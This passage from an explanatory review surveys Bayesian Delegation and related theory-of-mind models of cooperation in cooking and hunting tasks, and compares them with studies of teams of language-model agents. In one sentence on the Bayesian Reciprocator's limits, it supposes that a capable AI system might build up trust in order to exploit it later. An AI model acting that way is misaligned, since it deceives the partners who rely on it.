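With two agents, the prior helps much more than the updating. Removing the prior adds about 15 steps, while removing the updating adds only about 2, which is hardly larger than the margin of error. Two cooks who each assume that the team will choose the quickest available allocation agree most of the time without watching each other.

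Learning from others matters more in larger teams, because more cooks have more ways to duplicate someone's work or wait for something nobody is doing. With three agents, removing the updating adds nearly 7 steps, well outside the margin of error. The prior still matters more, since removing it adds 22 steps. Bayesian Delegation teams finish less than one step sooner with three members than with two, so the achievement is that the third cook doesn't slow the team down.

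Wang and colleagues conclude from their results that theory of mind is central to this kind of teamwork. The two-agent results support only a weaker claim, because a fixed-beliefs agent does almost as well without inferring anything from its teammate's actions. That agent still represents what its teammate is probably doing and can plan jointly.

The greedy and strict-division agents did badly partly because they cannot plan a handover, which made the fully divided kitchen nearly impossible for them. The chapter by Wang and colleagues shows that teams of these agents almost always ran out of time there. In the other two kitchens, both types averaged about 57 steps, against about 38 for Bayesian Delegation. The open kitchen with the simplest recipe required little coordination, and two greedy agents, which ignore their partners, finished in 24.4 steps, against 25.6 for two Bayesian Delegation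 agents.

Updating beliefs should help most with the salad in the fully divided kitchen, where neither agent can do everything and both have to settle on the same one of the three orders. Wang and colleagues say that agents that do not learn have trouble here and recover only by luck. But pairs with fixed beliefs were only modestly slower, averaging 35.8 steps against 30.9 for Bayesian Delegation.

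In a typical failure, one agent holds a plate and the other holds the lettuce that belongs on it. One of them has to put their object down, but greedy and fixed-beliefs agents often get stuck because neither does. A Bayesian Delegation agent can break the deadlock by putting the plate down, since this brings the team closer to finishing a sub-task.

Inference alone does not prevent deadlock. In a short conference abstract, Wang and colleagues described tests of agents that could infer their teammates' sub-tasks but could not plan jointly. Often each agent waited for the other to pass, so neither moved, like the two helpers in the corridor. Greedy agents sometimes did as well or better, possibly because an agent that ignores its partner does not stop to let it pass.

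An open kitchen can also be harder than a cramped one, because any given move has more possible reasons. An agent walking down the room might be fetching a plate, going around its partner or getting out of the way. In the first full conference paper, Wang and colleagues found that their agent did poorly in the open kitchen when the tomato and lettuce went on separate plates, the recipe with the most possible allocations. In the later book chapter, it was the fastest of the five agents in that setting, at 33.5 steps. The prior, the value of β and some of the rival agents changed between the two versions, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

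All five agents in the table start with the list of sub-tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried standard methods that learn a whole recipe by trial and error, but none succeeded within their computing budget, so the comparisons don't include them.

### Working with a different kind of partner

Ad hoc teamwork means working with partners one has never met or trained with. To test it, Wang and colleagues paired each type of agent with every other type. Their chapter gives the average number of steps for each pairing.

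| Partner | With its own kind | With Bayesian Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 38.3 |
| Uniform prior | 49.8 | 36.6 |
| Strict division | 71.6 | 59.1 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 58.9 |

Three of the four types did much better with a Bayesian Delegation partner than with a partner of their own type. One agent that can adapt, or at least has a sensible prior, seems to make up for much of what its partner lacks. Fixed-beliefs agents, the fourth type, gained nothing, but they were already doing well.

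The test does not show that Bayesian Delegation is a much better partner than its closest rivals. Averaged over all the other agent types, its teams took 48.3 steps, compared with 48.8 for the uniform-prior agent and 50.0 for the fixed-beliefs agent. The gap between the top two is smaller than the margin of error. The good partners differ from the bad ones mainly in being able to represent two agents sharing a sub-task. Agents without this ability averaged about 63 steps.

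The partners were also not very strange. All five types use the same planner and list of sub-tasks, and four of them are simplified versions of the fifth. A person, by contrast, might stop to think, misremember the recipe or chop the lettuce before anyone needs it.

### Comparison with human observers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people watching two cooks would reach the same conclusions as the model. They recruited 60 people online and showed them six short scenes. At several points in each scene, participants used sliders to rate how likely it was that each cook was doing a particular sub-task, or that the two were sharing one. Each person made 51 judgments. According to the preprint, 45 people remained in the analysis after a check that they understood the instructions.

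In one scene, an agent puts a chopped tomato on the counter. It could be passing the tomato to its partner for plating, or freeing its hands to chop the lettuce. A few steps later, passing becomes the more likely explanation, and both the model and the participants shifted towards it. In some scenes the model was much more confident than the participants, but both still rated the same allocation of tasks as most likely.

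In the preprint, the correlation between each model's probabilities and the participants' average ratings was 0.78 for Bayesian Delegation, 0.69 for both the uniform-prior and fixed-beliefs agents, 0.56 for strict division and 0.17 for the greedy agent. The prior and the updating therefore seem about equally useful for predicting people's judgments, although the prior mattered far more for finishing recipes quickly.

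In their conference paper, Wang and colleagues used an earlier version of the model and found a correlation of 0.73. The correlation fell to 0.64 without updating, and to 0.29 with neither updating nor an informative prior. The last figure is a useful baseline because that version of the model includes only information about which allocations are possible.

These correlations are good, but the 51 judgments behind them come from only six scenes, and ratings within a question depend on one another because the researchers rescaled them to add up to 1. The researchers also chose β = 1.3 to fit the same human data. Adjusting one number probably does not explain the whole advantage, but a new set of scenes would be a stronger test.

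The study's main limitation is that participants watched the agents but never cooked with them, so it does not show that people would find Bayesian Delegation a good teammate. An agent could infer people's intentions correctly and still be irritating to work with, for example by switching jobs too readily.

### What the model leaves out

The agents all receive the same reward, so they never have to choose between cooperating and competing, a choice that was central to the 2016 model. A Bayesian Delegation agent cannot recognise that a partner is hoarding the tomatoes on purpose, and can only interpret the hoarding as an unusual way of making the salad.

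The agents also see the whole kitchen and know the recipe, so they may be unsure who is chopping, but not what the dish is or whether there is another lettuce out of sight. They cannot communicate, which Wang and colleagues describe in the preprint as a risk, because agents have no other way to resolve a conflict that their inferences fail to settle. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions.

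Agents also plan poorly when they finish their part of a shared sub-task before their partner does. Suppose one agent has to pass a lettuce across the divider for the other to chop. Once it has put the lettuce on the counter, it should go and get a plate. But the sub-task is not complete until the lettuce is chopped, and the agent cannot tell that the rest depends only on its partner. It cannot prepare for plating either, because sub-tasks that are not yet possible have a probability of zero.

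Large teams are a harder problem because m sub-tasks and n agents give m to the power n allocations. Two agents and two sub-tasks give 4, three agents and four sub-tasks give 64, and ten agents and five sub-tasks give almost 10 million. Each agent must also plan for all its teammates as well as itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms "scale poorly with the number of agents". Even in these small kitchens, a simulation took about three hours on one processor core.

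They suggest that larger groups rely on methods that take less computation, such as hierarchies, roles and conventions. For example, one cook could always give way at the gap in the partly divided kitchen, and everyone could walk clockwise in the open kitchen. The 2016 model had a simple way of forming such habits, but Bayesian Delegation has none. Its agents discard their evidence whenever the list of sub-tasks changes, so even after making a hundred salads together, two agents start the next one with no record of who usually chops.

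## What the models imply for AI systems that work in teams

Programmers usually teach AI agents to cooperate by training them together. In self-play, copies of an agent play the same game millions of times and learn by trial and error which moves earn reward. The trained agents often play very well together but badly with anyone else. Suppose a red player and a blue player must go to different squares, one up and one down, to score. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse. If red from the first pair then plays with blue from the second, both go up and neither scores.

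The 2016 model and Bayesian Delegation suggest a different design, in which an AI teammate has a general model of how agents plan, uses it to infer what its partners intend, and plans with them. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019), which Tenenbaum co-wrote, gives the main argument for this design. A learner that has inferred that Bob likes ice cream can predict his path in any room where it can see the ice cream, while one that has only picked up the pattern "Bob often goes left, then up" can't use it once the room changes.

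In the kitchens, though, every agent knows who is on its team, has the same goal as the others, and starts with a hand-written list of sub-tasks. Few real settings meet all three conditions.

### Who is on whose team

Among three or more agents, two may cooperate to beat a third, so an observer needs to know who is cooperating with whom. Shum and colleagues represent such alliances by nesting two kinds of planning, planning together as a group agent and planning a best response to other agents. For example, B and C may plan as a group agent against A, expecting A to ignore them, while A plans a best response to their joint plan. An observer considers several such structures and uses inverse planning to infer which one best explains the agents' moves.

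An experiment tested the model on hunts with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, shared among the hunters who catch it, but at least two of them must step onto its square at once. Thirty-seven people watched nine short scenes and rated, at three moments in each, how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. Their average ratings correlated at 0.90 with the model's. In one scene, a hunter seems to follow another towards a stag and then turns back for a hare, and that move reversed both the participants' ratings and the model's.

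The participants also predicted the hunters' next moves. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with those of the joint-planning model, against 0.38 for a level-k model that had no joint planning. This suggests that observers expect hunters to plan as groups rather than just react to one another.

In these hunts, cooperating hunters always converge on the same stag, so a simple rule about who is approaching which animal might also identify the teams well. Shum and colleagues propose scenes with doors and blocked paths to rule out this explanation. Their model also only watches the hunt, without taking part. They acknowledge that it would scale poorly to larger groups. Three hunters can form teams in 5 ways, but ten can do so in 115,975, and the model must also account for how each team might plan against the others.

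### Partners with goals of their own

Even an agent that knows who is cooperating has to decide how much to do for them. The 2016 model left this rule open, with tit-for-tat as one candidate. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, propose a more general rule, the Bayesian Reciprocator. Tenenbaum is again a co-author. The agent's utility is

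Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ × Rⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is its belief, between 0 and 1, that j values payoffs by this same rule.

Suppose Bob can give up 1 point so that Alice gets 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3B to him and keeping is worth 0, so he gives when B is above 1/3. The simulations start B at 0.5, so Bob begins by giving. They split the remaining probability equally between two other types, selfish players and altruists who help everybody.

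Bob's next move depends on how he explains Alice's behaviour. Suppose players make the wrong move 5% of the time. If Alice refuses to give at the outset, she is probably selfish, so Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator falls to about 9% and he stops giving. But if Bob had refused first by mistake, a reciprocator in Alice's place would now think him selfish and refuse too, so her refusal is only weak evidence that she is selfish. Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator rises to about 66%, and he gives. A player who simply copied her last move would refuse, and the mistake would lead to further refusals.

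This requires Bob to know what Alice believes about him. To avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, he computes what an outsider would believe after seeing everything that he and Alice have both seen. Bayesian Delegation agents use a similar outside view when they interpret their own moves.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the rule in simulated populations of 10, whose members tend to copy the types that earn the most. The costs, benefits and options changed with every interaction. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. In nine-round games, they beat selfish players as long as the rate of mistaken actions stayed below 0.3. Reciprocators also did well when players met only once but could watch everyone else's interactions. But in that setting, selfish players took over when at least 7.5% of observations were wrong. Each player assumes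 that the others saw what it saw, so misperceptions make their beliefs diverge without anyone noticing.

These results come entirely from simulations, and the selfish players in the changing games consider only the current interaction. None of them builds up trust to exploit it later, as a capable AI system might. The rule would also be odd for an assistant. If Bob becomes sure that Alice is an altruist, B falls to zero and he stops helping her, because she does not share his rule. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator".

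### Training on many kitchens

The design claim assumes that joint training produces rigid partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) challenges that assumption. Kleiman-Weiner is a co-author, but Tenenbaum is not. A common remedy for rigid self-play is to train an agent with many different partners in one kitchen. Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent only with a copy of itself, but in constantly changing kitchens drawn from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. An agent can't succeed in all of these by memorising a route, so it has to learn something more general about the task and about sharing a space.

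The researchers then tested the agents in 100 new kitchens with partners from separate training runs. Two kinds of agent had trained in a single kitchen, one of them with many partners, and both scored zero in every new kitchen. The agents trained in multiple kitchens could still cooperate.

Eighty people also played with the agents, half in each of two kitchens. The agent trained across kitchens had never seen either layout. It scored higher than the one trained with many partners but lower than E3T, a leading method whose agents had trained in those two kitchens. People still rated it the better partner, finding it the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it bumped into them least often. Its score may have been lower partly because it adapted to people who were playing poorly.

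So an agent can work well with strangers without explicitly calculating what they intend. This weakens the claim that a teammate needs built-in inverse planning, although the trained network may have learned to anticipate its partners in some other way. Jha and colleagues did not compare their network with Bayesian Delegation. The network needed 3 billion steps of training, whereas Bayesian Delegation needs no training but relies on someone to write out the sub-tasks.

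### Cheaper ways to infer intentions

Other researchers have kept the Bayesian inference but tried to reduce the computation needed for planning and the amount of hand-written knowledge. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as "wait for the green light, then go", and can be predicted without working out anyone's deeper goals. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes many short programs that might explain what someone has done so far. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that correctly predicted those actions. If a robot picks up a toy and puts it on a chair, a program for moving toys to chairs gains weight. Once ROTE has found good programs, it can run them to predict many steps ahead with little computation.

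In a grid world, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as other people did, and better than a method that combined language models with inverse planning. But the researchers had given the players simple routines to act out, which favours a method built around scripts. People were still better at predicting some routines, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE only predicts actions, and these experiments do not show that an agent using it would be a good teammate.

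Zhi-Xuan's 2025 MIT thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, which Tenenbaum co-supervised, keeps inverse planning but makes it much faster. One system assumes that people plan a little at a time and make mistakes. It infers their goals faster than they act, even with hundreds of possible goals. A Bayesian Delegation simulation, by comparison, could take hours, though inferring a person's goal is a different problem from dividing work among a large team. A second system uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with a given goal would be to give a particular instruction, and combines that estimate with what the person does. Zhi-Xuan reports that when people's instructions are ambiguous, this system helps them much more reliably than a language model does alone.

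### Teams of language-model agents

Agents built on large language models can send messages, unlike Bayesian Delegation agents, but they still do much worse when they share a job without a central planner. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate requests that affected the same program. For instance, one user might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants the option of descending order. Each agent can satisfy its user by rewriting the same line, but the two new lines conflict.

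A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and given both requests succeeded on 62% of the tasks with conflicting edits. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded on 16%. On tasks where the two pieces of code had to fit together, the success rate was 86% with one agent and 57% with two. Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss.

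The pattern also appears outside coding. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of two to four simulated agents, the average success rate was 48.0% with a central planner, 39.6% when separate agents could exchange messages and 36.7% when they could not. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), language-model teams scored only about 6% at every level of difficulty, and tasks that required agents to act at the same time were especially hard.

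Some of these failures look like the ones Bayesian Delegation was designed to prevent. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) examined 100 failures in *Overcooked* and found that agents had nearly identical sub-tasks in 96 of them. The paper measured this by the similarity of the instructions. That may overstate the problem, since two cooks sometimes should work on the same thing.

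Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found more mixed causes in *CooperBench*, an earlier test of pairs of coding agents that could message each other. They studied 50 failed runs by hand. In 42%, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as though it had not. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in 26%, the agents failed to share information or answer questions. Better inference about partners could help most with the first group. It would do less about broken promises, which are closer to what Levesque and colleagues wanted joint commitments to prevent. The agents also worked on separate copies of the code, so they could not watch each other's edits as cooks watch each other's steps, and would have to infer intentions from messages.

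Reasoning more deeply about a partner is not enough to ensure coordination. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on grid games based on those in the 2016 paper. Pairs finished in about 6 to 8 steps when one agent reasoned exactly one level deeper than the other. Most other pairs failed to finish within the 30-step limit. Two level-1 agents, for example, both make way for each other. Mu and colleagues propose an agent that estimates its partner's level from past moves and adjusts its own.

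Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, came closest to testing the design claim directly. They cite Bayesian Delegation and use a similar calculation to infer a partner's current task in *Overcooked*. When the partner does something unlikely for that task, their agent stops what it is doing and prompts a language model for a new plan. They compared it with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that does not update its beliefs in this way.

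| Kitchen and agent | Correct about partner's task | Correct, but own task does not fit | Both on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, ProAgent | 78% | 41% | 30% |
| Open, Goel and colleagues | 79% | 20% | 15% |
| Ring, ProAgent | 71% | 38% | 30% |
| Ring, Goel and colleagues | 71% | 28% | 23% |

The middle column gives the share of decisions in which an agent had correctly identified its partner's task but chose or continued a task that did not complement it. The new method helped by making agents act on what they had inferred about their partners, and it barely changed how often those inferences were right. Bayesian Delegation largely avoids this failure to act on correct inferences because its agents choose their sub-tasks again at every step.

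The results also show how much performance depends on planning. In most settings, agents trained by trial and error still outscored Goel and colleagues' agent. In a kitchen where neither cook could finish alone, their agent averaged at most 45 points, compared with more than 1,300 in its best results elsewhere. They attribute the low score to the language model's poor planning. Their method has no equivalent of the group agent, which let Bayesian Delegation agents pass food across a divided kitchen. Inferring intentions is therefore a partial remedy for language-model teams. Agents also need to turn those inferences into compatible plans and keep to what they have agreed.

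### The position of Tenenbaum and his co-authors

In their 2025 paper on the Bayesian Reciprocator, Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and colleagues argue that an AI system working among people would ideally have a human-like theory of mind, so that it could understand, learn from and cooperate with them. They add that reasoning about what people intend and value may be essential for aligning AI with human values. They present their model as only one account of how such cooperation could work.

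*Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an essay Tenenbaum co-wrote, is more explicit about what is missing. It describes Bayesian Delegation as capturing a "basic, but fundamental, aspect of cooperation". But the essay is about partnerships that last for months or years, like that of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

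Long-term partners face considerations that nobody could have listed in advance, and current models of planning and theory of mind would need more time and memory than people have. Collins and colleagues suggest that people build small, rough theories of each other that cover only what matters at the moment, and revise them as they go. Partners also invent their own vocabulary, whereas most models of communication use a fixed set of phrases.

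A collaboration can be efficient and still feel unfair or joyless, so Collins and colleagues want researchers to also measure whether people find working together respectful, dignified and fair. The essay leaves open how far its account of human partnership applies to people working with AI, because people and AI are such different partners.
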